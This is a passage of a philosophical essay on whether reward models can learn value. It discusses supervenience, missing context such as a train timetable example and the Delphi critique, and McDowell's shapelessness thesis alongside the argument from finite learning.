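We can also be certain that f exists while knowing almost nothing about it. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that two identical acts must be equally right, even if they disagree about which acts are right.

### Jackson's argument that goodness is a descriptive property

In 1998, Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion from supervenience that evaluative properties are themselves descriptive properties. These are the kind of properties that words such as "round" or "accelerating" refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simplified version of his argument in two steps.

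The first step is to list every complete description that f maps to "good" and define the property of fitting some description on this enormous list. Necessarily, all and only good things have this property. The second step is the principle that two properties are the same if they necessarily belong to exactly the same things. Goodness is therefore this descriptive property.

Critics mostly attack the second step. Necessarily, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles look like different properties. Jackson's defenders can reply that this is one property with two descriptions. Campbell Brown defends the principle by arguing that we should believe in a property only if it helps explain something, and that it can do so only by distinguishing some possibilities from others. Many philosophers now doubt that explanation always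 works by distinguishing possibilities. The triangle example seems to support their doubt, since a proof can start from equal sides and arrive at equal angles, which would be odd if these were the same property.

The second step makes no difference to prediction, because a network that computed f would output the right verdicts whether goodness is the property on Jackson's list or merely always accompanies it. The argument also doesn't make f easier to find, since a property can count as descriptive even if no description of it is short enough for anyone to write down.

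### Judges who treat like cases differently

The discussion so far concerns value itself, but annotators supply judgements of value. In 1988 James Klagge distinguished ontological supervenience, a relation between properties, from ascriptive supervenience, a requirement on people who make judgements. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, anyone who believes that two circumstances are identical in all base respects but treats them as ethically different makes a mistake. The mistake might be a false judgement, an unjustified one, a misuse of words, or a moral failing such as unfairness.

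People can violate ascriptive supervenience, as they can any norm, but nothing can violate ontological supervenience if it is true. An annotator might compare the same two responses on Monday and again on Friday and choose differently, although nothing that matters to the user has changed. Neither response can have become more or less helpful, so at most one of her choices identifies the better response.

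She may not even have broken Klagge's norm, which applies only to cases the judge believes to be alike. If she has forgotten Monday's pair, she has no reason to think she is treating like cases differently. An annotator can therefore obey the norm whenever she sees that it applies and still produce labels that no function of the two responses can reproduce.

Deliberate inconsistency may not always be irrational, either. Allan Gibbard argued that a complete plan of action can't permit an act in one situation and forbid it in another that is factually identical. Franzén, following Sturgeon, sees no contradiction in a planner who, on a whim, acts one way the first time and another way the second. Annotators often have occasion to choose on a whim, since they may have to pick between two jokes they find equally funny.

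The annotator's choices may still be a function of something larger. If D describes the responses and their circumstances, and S describes the annotator's state (her memory, mood, standards and reading of the instructions), then

choice = g(D, S)

The function g exists because the annotator's brain produces her choice from what she reads and the state she is in, S. If chance plays a part, g gives the probability of each choice. But the usual reward model receives no information about S, so it can at best learn how people choose on average across the states they happened to be in.

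An annotator can be perfectly consistent and still make choices that don't follow f, for example by always picking the longer answer. Ontological supervenience therefore matters mainly to whether a reward model can track value, and an annotator's consistency matters mainly to whether the model can predict her choices.

### Why would judges have to be consistent?

Some philosophers think the demand that judges evaluate like things alike is the more basic one. Expressivists hold that evaluative judgements express attitudes, such as approval or plans, rather than beliefs about evaluative facts. Blackburn argued that supervenience is a puzzle for their opponents, the realists, who think there are such facts. Suppose someone breaks a promise and thereby maximises happiness. Even given a full natural description of the act, the meanings of words don't settle whether it was wrong, so both answers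 are conceivable. But it is not conceivable that two acts fit that description and only one of them is wrong. The puzzle for realists is why this is impossible if "wrong" names a separate property.

Dreier suggests realists could reply that it may be part of the meaning of "good" that it names some natural property, as it is part of the meaning of "water" that it names a physical kind. Competent speakers would then know that physical duplicates can't differ in being water, and that natural duplicates can't differ in being good, even if they didn't know which kind or property the word names. Franzén grants that this may work for morality but thinks it far-fetched for "nice room".

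Expressivists explain supervenience by what evaluative talk is for. Hare thought people use it to teach one another their standards, which requires a pattern the learner can recognise. Blackburn held that attitudes are supposed to guide decisions. In Ridge's version, it would make no sense to recommend actions for their features while recommending only one of two actions with exactly the same features.

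These explanations explain why people generally prefer consistency, but critics doubt that they account for supervenience. Guidance and teaching require consistency only in situations that people might actually face, whereas supervenience extends to every possible world. A rule can also be useful without being part of what words mean. Dreier adds that explaining why people should judge like cases alike doesn't explain why value itself can't differ between those cases. Blackburn and Gibbard later defended ordinary talk of moral truth, so they need to explain both.

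Franzén tries to explain the strong version directly. On his account, "this wine is tasty" is true or false only relative to a world and a sensibility, which is a complete set of verdicts on everything one might taste. Someone who likes a wine likes its flavour, and another glass with the same flavour has the property she likes, so she must like its flavour too. This gives weak supervenience. For the strong version, he argues that when we ask what would be tasty in other possible circumstances, we change the world but keep our own sensibility. In his example, a speaker claims that a very cheap wine would be tasty if he had never trained his palate on better ones. The claim is false on this account, because the speaker's actual, trained palate still determines what counts as tasty.

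The first part of this seems too hasty as an account of actual people. Someone can enjoy the first glass of a wine and be tired of the same flavour by the fifth. Franzén could say that the drinker's sensibility has changed, which is reasonable, since he leaves time out of his formulas for simplicity. But then supervenience holds only relative to a person's sensibility at a given moment. If he is right, there is also a separate function f for each sensibility rather than a single f for funniness, so when annotators with different senses of humour label the same jokes, their labels come from different functions.

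### Doubts about supervenience

Gideon Rosen questions how strong this necessity is. He thinks a world could be just like ours in every non-normative respect but have different fundamental moral principles. He still holds that moral principles are necessary in a weaker sense, which he calls normative necessity. Dreier replies that this makes morality a matter of luck, since a parent's love for a child could have been evil even if nothing else about the parent or child were different.

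Dreier's objection has some force, but who is right matters little for reward models. According to Rosen, we keep the moral principles fixed when we ask what would happen if some ordinary fact were different. The function f would then still hold for every response that a language model could write and every situation in which someone could read it. It would fail only in remote possibilities that no developer could bring about.

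Joseph Raz thought that supervenience was of no use. *The Irrelevance of Supervenience* (2025) takes its subject from a section of his paper "The Truth in Particularism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz argued that the general thesis doesn't supply specific principles that explain why particular things are good, or guarantee that anyone could find them. He concluded that if we should accept only theoretical claims that help explain something, we have no reason to accept this one. The encyclopedia replies that the general thesis explains the many specific cases in which duplicates can't differ. That is a fair reason to believe the thesis, but Raz is right about its limits, and they apply in much the same way to a developer looking for f.

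Roberts denies that supervenience is a conceptual truth. She thinks the arguments for it overlook some conceivable views. For example, perhaps we can say what makes a person kind only in further evaluative terms, such as "considerate" or "sensitive". The usual reply is that supervenience looks even more secure for such words than for "good". It is very hard to believe that two worlds could be alike in every non-evaluative respect while Doris's action is brave in only one of them.

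Sturgeon argues that no substantive version of supervenience is acceptable to every reasonable view of ethics, because each way of describing the base conflicts with at least one such view. If the base is natural facts, a theist can object that two naturally identical worlds might differ in what God wants. If it is non-evaluative facts, someone who thinks that goodness simply is pleasantness, and that pleasantness is a basic feature of the world, can object. On that view, pleasantness is an evaluative property, so two worlds could differ in how much of it they contain without any non-evaluative difference. If the base is all facts, nobody can object, but the claim is empty.

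Ridge's solution is to combine two bases, so that two worlds can't differ normatively without differing in either their non-normative or their descriptive properties. Someone who thinks pleasantness is normative can accept this because pleasantness is also descriptive. Roberts adapts a different proposal from McPherson, in which the base includes every property except irreducibly normative ones and those whose definitions must mention them. A related worry applies to the further claim that things are good *because of* natural facts. In *Normative Appeals to the Natural*, Väyrynen finds no adequate justification for this claim that everyone who accepts it could share.

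These repairs may not satisfy everyone, but the remaining disputes are about unusual properties such as divine wishes and irreducible pleasantness. They give no reason to think that two answers could have the same wording, truth, readership and consequences but differ in helpfulness. They also don't support a small base, since every serious candidate includes much more than the words of a prompt and a response.

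## Does the text of an output contain everything its evaluation depends on?

A reward model can often score a response correctly even though its input leaves out most of the facts that determine the response's value. The sentence "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't contain proof that it is true, but a reward model can learn to score it correctly because the fact that makes it true is the same in every case the model will score. The model can go wrong when the relevant facts vary between situations while the text stays the same.

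Let T be the text of a prompt and response, and let V be the verdict that the response deserves in a particular situation. A rule that computes V from T alone exists if and only if

any two situations with the same T deserve the same V.

A rule that judges an output by its text alone can be right in every case only if the correct verdict supervenes on the text, meaning that the verdict can't differ unless the text does. If the same text deserves different verdicts in two situations, any such rule gets at least one of them wrong.

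The text of two responses is sometimes enough to compare them, even when it isn't enough to judge either one alone. How useful an explanation of photosynthesis is depends on the reader's age, which the text may not reveal. But if two explanations are identical except that one misspells "chlorophyll", the one with the correct spelling is better for readers of every age. A fact that isn't in the text affects a comparison only if it matters more to one response than to the other.

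### A train that runs five days in seven

Suppose that people ask an assistant how to reach the city by nine the next morning, and it answers "Take the 8.15 train". The 8.15 runs from Monday to Friday. Nobody mentions the day, and people ask about each day equally often. Let the answer's value be 1 when the train runs and 0 when it doesn't. The text is the same all week, so a reward model must give it a single score, *s*, and the average squared error is

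(5/7)(1 − s)² + (2/7)(0 − s)²

This is smallest when *s* is 5/7, or 0.71, which is the average value of the answer. The squared error is then 0.08 on a weekday and 0.51 at a weekend, an average of 0.20. That figure is the variance of the answer's value given its text. For any text and any score,

average squared error = variance of V given T + (s − average of V given T)²

More data can shrink only the second term. A developer's estimate of the average would typically be off by about 0.05 after 70 labelled examples and by about 0.002 after 70,000, but the 0.20 would remain. Logarithmic loss behaves similarly. If the model has to give a probability that the answer is right, 0.71 is again the best choice, and the resulting loss of 0.60 is not much better than the 0.69 from always predicting 0.5.

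The average unavoidable error depends on how common such texts are. It is 0.02 if one text in ten is like the train answer and the text alone determines the verdict on the rest. The condition fails, but a reward model could still score most responses correctly.

How much an answer's correctness varies from day to day also depends on its wording. "Take the 8.15, or the 8.05 at weekends" is right every day if both trains run as described, so the variance is zero. GPT-4's advice to check a recent source for the name of South Africa's president similarly helps if the president has changed.

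### Identical works that differ in value

Philosophers of art have long argued about whether two things that look or read exactly alike can differ in value. Walton's *Aesthetic Properties* restates the thesis of his 1970 article "Categories of Art" that even the most thorough examination of a work cannot by itself reveal its aesthetic properties. Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints part of the article's main example. Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that bulge from the wall in various ways. Picasso's picture seems violent and dynamic to us, but Walton thinks it would seem cold, lifeless or restful to these people, because they would take its colours and shapes for granted and notice how flat it is.

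According to Walton, we see a work as belonging to a category. We tend to ignore features that are standard for the category, such as the flatness of paintings, and respond to those that vary between its members. He imagines a society that makes guernicas, works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's "Guernica" but with surfaces moulded in different ways. People there would see Picasso's painting as a guernica, so they would tend to ignore its colours and respond to its flatness.

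The 1970 article gives four considerations for deciding which category is correct: how well the work fits the category, how rewarding it is when seen that way, what the artist intended, and whether the artist's society recognised the category. The last two are historical facts that a viewer cannot establish by examining the work alone.

In 1970, Walton doubted that the aesthetic properties of literature were perceptual in the way his theory required. He now thinks that being struck by a story's wit is similar enough to hearing a song's serenity, and that people experience a text *as* a detective story or a nursery rhyme. The theory can then apply to a joke by an AI assistant. Suppose a user asks for a limerick and the last line doesn't rhyme. The limerick is botched if she wanted an ordinary one, but the missing rhyme may be the funniest part if she collects anti-jokes.

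Savcic (2025), building on Walton's theory, argues that we can't evaluate images made by the program AICAN as we evaluate human art, because they lack the extrinsic properties (those that depend on a thing's relations to other things) needed to put them in a correct category. This argument seems weaker for an assistant's responses, because the person who asks for a limerick has an intention and names a category that her society recognises.

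Walton's theory also gives some reason for optimism about reward models. He points out that we often see works in the right category without knowing their history, because exposure to other works has trained us to do so automatically. A network trained on many jokes might learn to do something similar. Even when a joke's category depends on facts outside the text, the text can be good evidence of those facts.

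### Forgeries and copied poems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original. It has a different author and a lower price, and whether it is equally beautiful is controversial. Walton thinks that being a forgery can change which category a painting should be seen in, and therefore its aesthetic properties, even if nobody can see the difference.

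Jorge Luis Borges described a literary equivalent in "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Menard, a modern French writer, composes passages that match Cervantes's *Don Quixote* word for word. Davies (1991), in *Works, Texts, and Contexts*, quotes the narrator's comparison of the two writers' versions of a sentence describing history as the mother of truth. The narrator reads it as merely rhetorical praise of history when Cervantes writes it, but as the astounding idea that historical truth is what we judge to have happened when it comes from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James.

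*Constructive thoughts on Pierre Menard* explains that contextualists use the Pierre Menard story to argue that identical texts can differ in aesthetic properties, because these depend partly on a work's history and cultural setting. The philosopher Arthur Danto concluded from the story that two literary works can share one text, according to *Can Pierre Menard be the author of Don Quixote?*. Nelson Goodman held that a literary work is just its text, so Menard has only produced Cervantes's work again. Davies replies with a case in which several poets are writing short poems at the same time and two of them independently produce the same words. He counts two poems there, but only one if a single poet types on a keyboard connected to several printers. He objects that Goodman can't distinguish the two cases.

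Suppose a user asks for an original verse for a greetings card she plans to sell, and the assistant gives her, word for word, a little-known poem by a living author. The verse would have been fine if nobody had written it before, but now it could get her into legal trouble. Goodman can agree with that whatever he thinks about Menard, so a developer doesn't need to know how many works there are. The verse would also be worth less to her if the assistant had given it to a thousand other card makers, and a reward model that scores one response at a time has no information about the other responses.

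### What the text leaves out

Usefulness depends on outside facts even more plainly than beauty does. The missing facts fall into five groups.

| Missing fact | How it can matter | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's situation | "Take ibuprofen" may help someone with a sprained ankle but harm someone who also has a stomach ulcer | The user, if she knows that it matters |
| The date and the state of the world | "Jacob Zuma" was the right answer in 2016 but isn't now | The developer, by adding the date or search results |
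| The origin of the text | A verse may be new or copied | Partly, a search of earlier texts |
| Later consequences | A business plan may succeed or fail | Nobody, when the model scores the response |
| The annotator | One person enjoys a pun that another finds tiresome | The developer, if records of who judged what exist |

The quality of a response can depend on several facts outside its text. Suppose an assistant writes a one-line command that uses the program sed to edit a file. The command may work on most Linux machines but fail on a Mac, whose version of sed requires an extra argument to edit a file in place. Even if the command runs, it may damage a file that the user will need next month. A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by running the command on a test machine, but only if that machine resembles the user's.

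The annotator is a special case because their dislike of puns, for example, may change only the label, whereas a patient's ulcer changes how good the advice is for that patient. If Franzén is right about humour, though, how good a pun is also depends on whose sense of humour is being considered.

### When the annotator doesn't know either

A missing fact can change the value of a response without changing anyone's verdict on it. Suppose an annotator labels "Take the 8.15 train" as right or wrong using a weekday timetable, without knowing which day the traveller meant. She marks it right every time, so a reward model that learns to score it 1 will always match her labels. But if the train runs only on weekdays and the traveller is equally likely to mean any day of the week, the answer is wrong two times in seven. The model's mean squared error against the answer's real value is then 2/7, or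 about 0.29.

Now suppose the travellers label the answer themselves, after trying to catch the train. Their labels vary, so the best score is 0.71 and the error on the labels is 0.20. This second reward model predicts its labels less well than the first but is closer to the real value of the answer. Testing accuracy on new labels can therefore detect missing context only if the labellers had that context.

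Most of the prompts InstructGPT's annotators worked with came from customers, and the annotators had to guess what those customers wanted the outputs for. Facts that only the customer knew could hardly have affected the annotators' labels, however much they mattered to the customer.

A developer might reply that annotators should judge a response only by what the assistant could have known. If a patient writes to a doctor and doesn't mention an ulcer, we don't blame the doctor for overlooking it. By this standard, "Take the 8.15 train" is as reasonable an answer on Saturday as on Tuesday, and much of the missing context no longer matters.

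This is a sensible standard for judging assistants, but it changes what the scores are supposed to track. A reward model could track reasonableness perfectly and still give a high score to an answer that leaves someone stranded on a platform. The standard also only partly solves the problem. If the assistant had access to the date and the reward model doesn't, it lacks a fact that bears on how reasonable the answer was. And a reasonable assistant would probably ask which day the traveller meant.

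### Moral verdicts on a few words

A few extra words can reverse a moral verdict. Delphi, a system that Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a short description of an act and outputs a judgement. It outputs "wrong" for killing a bear, "bad" for killing a bear to please your child, and "okay" for killing a bear to save your child. The first description covers both of the other cases, so no single verdict can be right for every act it describes.

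Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, use Delphi to criticise the project of computing moral judgements from text. Many of its inputs, such as "stealing money if you are bored", don't identify who is acting or in what circumstances. Even the type of question can be unclear. "Should I do my homework?" may be about the asker's desires or goals, or about the rules, and it could be an ethical question only if it is about the rules. Talat and colleagues add that it is unclear which forms of context a particular moral decision requires, and that this may be impossible to determine in advance.

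They also cite a 2016 experiment by Francis and colleagues, in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when reading about them than when acting in a virtual reality simulation. This is good evidence that people's responses to a text can differ from how they would respond to the situation it describes. It is weaker evidence about which verdict is right, because the simulation may have distorted people's judgement as easily as the text did.

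Talat and colleagues argue that even a system that predicted new judgements well could at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Delphi's training data combines several collections, in which much of the text comes from Reddit and judgements come from paid online workers. Where demographic information is available, these workers overwhelmingly describe themselves as white and American. Even if each description of an act is complete, it therefore leaves out context about when the act was judged and the backgrounds of the people who judged it.

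Talat and colleagues also think it is a category error to average moral judgements as if they were guesses at the weight of an ox. A crowd's average guess can be very accurate because the ox has a weight. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce those views as moral verdicts. They argue that Jiang and colleagues can't avoid this objection by describing Delphi as a model of what people think, because a system that outputs moral judgements prescribes how people should act.

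The score of 0.71 in the train example is an average over days. Each day has a definite answer that more context would reveal, so context can reduce the variance to zero. When the average is over people who disagree about morality, more context may leave much of the variance, because those people may still disagree when they have all the facts.

Talat and colleagues' objection to judging snippets without context applies less to reward models than to Delphi, because a prompt can run to many paragraphs and include the user's circumstances. Their objection about whose judgements the data contains applies equally to both.

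### Choosing the right facts or having more of them

People deal with missing context partly by asking questions. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) models mathematically how much the ability to ask is worth. In one of its motivating examples, a patient has dizziness and an electrolyte imbalance, which a doctor may interpret differently if she learns that he is fasting. An algorithm with no input for fasting can't make that adjustment.

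In the model, *n* yes-or-no facts describe each person, and a function *f* of those facts gives the quantity of interest, such as how ill the person is. Both evaluators always see certain standard facts. The algorithm also sees a large share of the optional facts, the same ones for everybody. The human evaluator sees a smaller share but can look at different facts for each person. Each evaluator's estimate is the average of *f* over everyone who matches the person on the facts that evaluator sees. To favour the human evaluator, Iakovlev and Liang assume that she learns the optional facts that leave the person best off. The value of context is how much better off the person is than if she had seen only the standard facts.

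This value can be large. Suppose there are 100 facts about a person, and the quantity is *c* if the first two match and −*c* if they don't. Someone who sees only the first fact has to estimate 0. If the first two facts match, learning the second moves the estimate to *c*, whereas learning any of the other 98 leaves it at 0. In the train example, how useful the advice is likewise depends on the day, and no amount of information about the traveller's job or diet would replace knowing the day.

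Iakovlev and Liang nevertheless prove that the *expected* value of context falls to zero as the number of facts grows. They assume that the person has no idea beforehand which optional facts matter or in which direction, and that longer descriptions don't make the quantity more predictable overall. With more facts, there are more sets of facts to choose from, but each choice also leaves the evaluator averaging over many more possible cases, and this second effect outweighs the first.

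Suppose there are 20 optional facts, and a coin toss sets *f* to 0 or 1 for each of their 1,048,576 combinations. A human who learns two facts still averages over 262,144 combinations, so her estimate will be very close to 0.5. Of the 211 ways to choose up to two facts, even the most favourable will typically move her estimate by only about 0.003. An algorithm given 18 of the facts averages over just four combinations, so its estimate can easily be 0.25 or 0.75.

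People who want an accurate evaluation should therefore prefer the algorithm once there are enough facts. If the human evaluator sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, 14 facts are enough, under fairly mild conditions on how much people care about the result. But a risk-averse worker whose wage equals his evaluation should prefer the human evaluator, because a better-informed evaluation makes his wage riskier.

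Reward models still need context, because the algorithm wins in this model by seeing more facts than the human, whereas a typical reward model sees only what the user typed and what the assistant replied. The result also depends on ignorance about which facts matter. Iakovlev and Liang show that it can fail when only a few facts matter and the person can disclose them all, or when the person already knows what some of them imply. Their example is a patient who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises his risk of thyroid disease. In many questions to assistants, the user likewise knows that a particular fact matters, such as the day for a traveller or the operating system for a programmer.

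Text also gives a reward model some of a human evaluator's flexibility. An algorithm with a fixed set of inputs receives only what its developers chose to include, but a user can write "I'm fasting" in a prompt even if no developer thought to ask. She may not realise that it matters, though, and a reward model that scores a finished response can't ask her, as a doctor could.

### Is there an end to the relevant facts?

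Iakovlev and Liang open their paper with the surgeon Atul Gawande's remark that a formula may be good at predicting whether someone will go to a film in the next week, but anyone who knows that the person has a broken leg will predict better. No formula, he argues, can allow for every such exception.

Gawande is surely right that the list of possible exceptions has no end, but how much this matters depends on how often the unlisted ones occur. If together they reverse one verdict in 1,000, they add a variance of about 0.001. If they reverse one in ten, they add 0.09, nearly half as much as in the train example. Averages can also mislead when the rare cases are the worst ones. Medical advice that seriously harms one reader in 1,000 is bad advice, but it would barely affect a reward model's average error.

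The context needed to evaluate an output seems open-ended across all questions but often finite for a particular one, and people who know the subject can usually say what to ask. No fixed form could cover everything that people ask assistants about, but a pharmacist who recommends ibuprofen has a manageable set of things to check, such as ulcers, kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines. Knowing what to ask doesn't help with consequences that nobody can foresee yet, or with facts that users would rather keep private.

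Adding context can also spread a developer's labels over more cases. Each new yes-or-no fact can double the number of cases, so ten facts could split one text into 1,024. If she had 10,000 labels for that text, she would have about ten per case. The more facts she adds, the more she has to rely on similar cases getting similar verdicts, which supervenience doesn't guarantee.

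## Is there a pattern in what people judge good that examples can teach?

Suppose a developer could give a reward model every fact that bears on how good a response is. The right verdict would then be a function of the input. The model would still have to learn that function from a limited number of labelled examples, which is easy for some functions and impossible for others.

### A rule and a lookup table

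Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible descriptions of a response. Supervenience alone guarantees only that responses with the same description get the same verdict, so it implies nothing about the verdicts on unlabelled descriptions. The verdicts could follow no pattern, like a lookup table with a separate entry for each description. The entry for an unlabelled description could then be either good or bad, and the table would still match every label so far.

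Now suppose the developer knows that a response is good exactly when it has every feature on a certain list, but she doesn't know which features are on the list. There are again 1,048,576 possibilities, since each feature is either on the list or off it. But a list that gives the wrong verdict on more than 5% of responses has less than a 0.95^m chance of matching *m* randomly drawn labels. The chance that any such list matches them all is therefore below

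1,048,576 × 0.95^m

which falls under 5% when *m* reaches 329. With 329 labels, she can be 95% confident that any list that fits them will give the right verdict on at least 95% of new responses from the same source.

She can do this because she assumes a certain kind of rule and uses the examples only to choose among rules of that kind. Neural networks have built-in assumptions too, because their design and training make them more likely to learn some functions than others. These assumptions help only if the true function is of a kind the network is likely to learn. Some philosophers think that value may follow no such pattern.

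### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 John McDowell suggested that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers call this thesis shapelessness. McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie. According to Roberts in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), McDowell took them to hold that someone who calls an act cruel detects a non-evaluative feature of it and has an attitude to that feature. If they were right, an outsider who didn't share the attitude could still learn to use the word by learning to spot the feature.

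McDowell thought that the things people judge good might have no common feature to spot. Roberts illustrates the point with tact. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone may be impolite, but it can be tactful if it stops her from making a blunder. An outsider given a long list of such acts, described only as words and movements, might not know how to continue it.

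Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, separates a weaker version of the thesis from a stronger one. On the weaker version, the *meaning* of "tactful" doesn't include a non-evaluative pattern that unites tactful acts. On the stronger version, no such pattern exists. Only the stronger version should worry a developer, because a network that found a pattern in tactful replies could use it even if the pattern wasn't part of the word's meaning.

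McDowell argued that the stronger version is compatible with supervenience, but he didn't claim to prove it. Even if any two acts that differ in tact also differ in some other way, tactful acts need not all be alike in some other way. Roberts says there is no knockdown argument for or against shapelessness.

Shapelessness also allows for rough descriptions. Roberts accepts that we may be able to say that tactful acts have something to do with concern for other people's feelings, as long as this doesn't pick out exactly the tactful ones. This matters because a reward model can be useful if it is right about most of the responses it scores. Suppose that some non-evaluative description fits nine in ten of the tactful replies that a language model writes, and few of its other replies. A network that learnt this description would be decent at identifying tactful replies, even if the set of all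 possible tactful acts were shapeless.

### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy's holism describes one way a pattern could fail. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Väyrynen quotes an example from Simon Kirchin in which not sharing chocolate with a young child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. Even then, sharing it might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings.

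AI outputs also have features that change sides. A joke can improve a reply about a holiday and ruin a reply about a funeral:

| Topic | Value with a joke | Value without a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 1 | 0 |
| Funeral | 0 | 1 |

A model that gives every joke the same number of points can't reproduce these values, because a joke should add points for the holiday and subtract them for the funeral. Adding one term for the combination of a joke and a funeral would fix this, and neural networks routinely learn such combinations.

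Holism makes learning difficult only if there is no pattern in when a feature counts for an output and when it counts against. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, a joke can appear alongside 524,288 combinations of the other 19. If its effect varied arbitrarily among them, a model would have to learn the effect separately for each combination. Roberts thinks shapelessness brings with it a radical holism, on which nobody can specify in advance which features will make an act tactful, and people have to evaluate each case as it comes. She thinks it also brings particularism, the view that no general principles about tactful acts are both true and useful.

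Väyrynen doubts that particularism follows. It could be true that, all else equal, kicking a dog is cruel and teasing a sensitive person is cruel, even if the two have nothing in common except their cruelty. He seems to be right, and this helps the developer, because a network could learn a long list of rough principles from examples, provided that new cases mostly fall under principles already on it.

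### The argument from finite learning

People learn to use evaluative words without being taught every case. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this to argue against shapelessness in 2000. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) presents their argument in four steps.

1. People are finite, so they learn a word such as "wrong" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply the word correctly to new cases.
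3. The best explanation is that they have latched on to something that the examples and the new cases have in common.
4. Wrong acts therefore share a pattern, although it may be enormously complex.

The pattern needn't be a single feature. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common apart from being games, and that overlapping similarities connect them, as in a family. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games would still share a disjunctive feature. If every game had a winner, a ball or a board, then all games would share the feature of having at least one of the three.

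One objection is that such patterns are trivial, since any group of things shares the feature of belonging to that group. Tsu answers on his opponents' behalf that a list of features is less trivial than a list of games. This is again the difference between a rule and a lookup table. A learner can apply "it has a winner, a ball or a board" to a newly invented game, but not "it is chess, tennis or snap". If a disjunction has nearly as many parts as there are cases, learning it is no easier than memorising the cases.

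Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. If wrong acts had nothing non-evaluative in common, they say, it would be incredible that people called them all "wrong" so consistently. Tsu replies that people consistently use the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

People use the word "jade" consistently for two different minerals, so consistent use doesn't require a single underlying resemblance. The category can still be learned from examples, since anyone who has studied labelled samples of both minerals can sort new pieces. But they can't work out from those samples whether people would accept some third mineral as jade. Similarly, whether examples can teach "wrong" depends on how often a new act resembles wrongs that people have already labelled, and how often it is unlike any of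 them.

### Prototypes, defaults and filial piety

Tsu mostly criticizes step 3, the claim that learners must have found something common to all the cases. He takes one objection from Jay Garfield, who argued that a pattern would have to be short and clear for people to learn it. Yet hardly anyone has tried to state the pattern behind "game", let alone "wrong". If the pattern is too complex to state, Tsu says, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn it.

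This objection looks weaker now than in 2012. Image classifiers learn to recognise cats from examples, and they store what they learn in millions of numbers that nobody can summarise. People may learn differently, but the classifiers show that a finite system can learn a pattern that nobody can put into words.

Tsu also takes explanations from psychology and the study of reasoning. Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they have learnt what typical birds are like. John Horty describes competence with a concept as a grasp of defaults. For example, we infer that Tweety flies when we are told that Tweety is a bird, but withdraw the inference when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Neither explanation depends on a feature that all birds share.

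Both accounts may succeed against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who wanted a feature common to every case, but neither supports the idea that examples can't teach value. Resemblance to a typical bird is a pattern, and so is a default with exceptions, and a network can learn either. But if typical cruel acts resemble one another only in being cruel, a learner that can't already recognise cruelty won't see the resemblance.

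That is roughly McDowell's view, and Tsu illustrates it with an example. A grown man puts on a colourful costume and dances in front of his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety, but a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why they count as piety. On this view, people who have the concept share a way of life, including their interests, feelings and sense of what resembles what.

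McDowell's reply exposes a gap in step 3, which is easiest to see with the lookup table. A learner who starts with nothing can't learn a table of a million arbitrary verdicts from a few hundred examples. But if she already has two such tables in her head and needs to find out which one her neighbours use, a single example on which the tables differ will let her get every new case right. She succeeds because of what she already knew, even though the verdicts follow no short rule. People also bring a lot to learning the word "cruel", such as their own experience of pain and embarrassment, and their teachers have had similar experiences.

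Jackson, Pettit and Smith could respond that whatever people bring to their judgements must fit inside a finite brain. This limits how disorderly human verdicts can be, since no brain holds an endless list of unrelated cases. But a brain is very large, and the pattern in its verdicts may not be much simpler to describe than the brain itself. The argument from finite learning is therefore good evidence that something could predict people's verdicts on new cases, but weak evidence that a learner with no human background could do so after a few thousand examples.

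### Words that nobody can define

Väyrynen thinks both sides have misread the evidence. Nobody can say what all cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" or an equivalent word, and philosophers have treated this as a special fact about evaluation. But it seems equally true of "painful", and attempts to define even "horse" and "red" in other terms have run into notorious difficulties. He adds that words for the structures of an organism may have no equivalent at the level of genes and cells, since the same structure can develop even after biologists disable a gene that usually contributes to it. If words in general are hard to define in other terms, the difficulty of defining "cruel" has nothing to do with value.

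Image classifiers can recognise horses in photographs they weren't trained on, although nobody has a satisfactory definition of a horse. So if "cruel" is hard to define only in the way "horse" is, the lack of a definition is no reason to think examples can't teach it. But the comparison doesn't show that they can, because horses look alike and it is disputed whether cruel acts are alike in any comparable way.

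Context also explains some of the apparent disorder, although Väyrynen says he doesn't think it explains all of it. A bumblebee is old at a much younger age than a redwood, so a list of old things that includes both will show no pattern in age. But if the conversation is only about redwoods, the old ones are those above a certain age. Similarly, people disagree about whether clarity, originality or rigour matters most in a philosopher. But when a philosophy department hires, it can settle which qualities count and how much, and the candidates it then calls good may well have those qualities in common.

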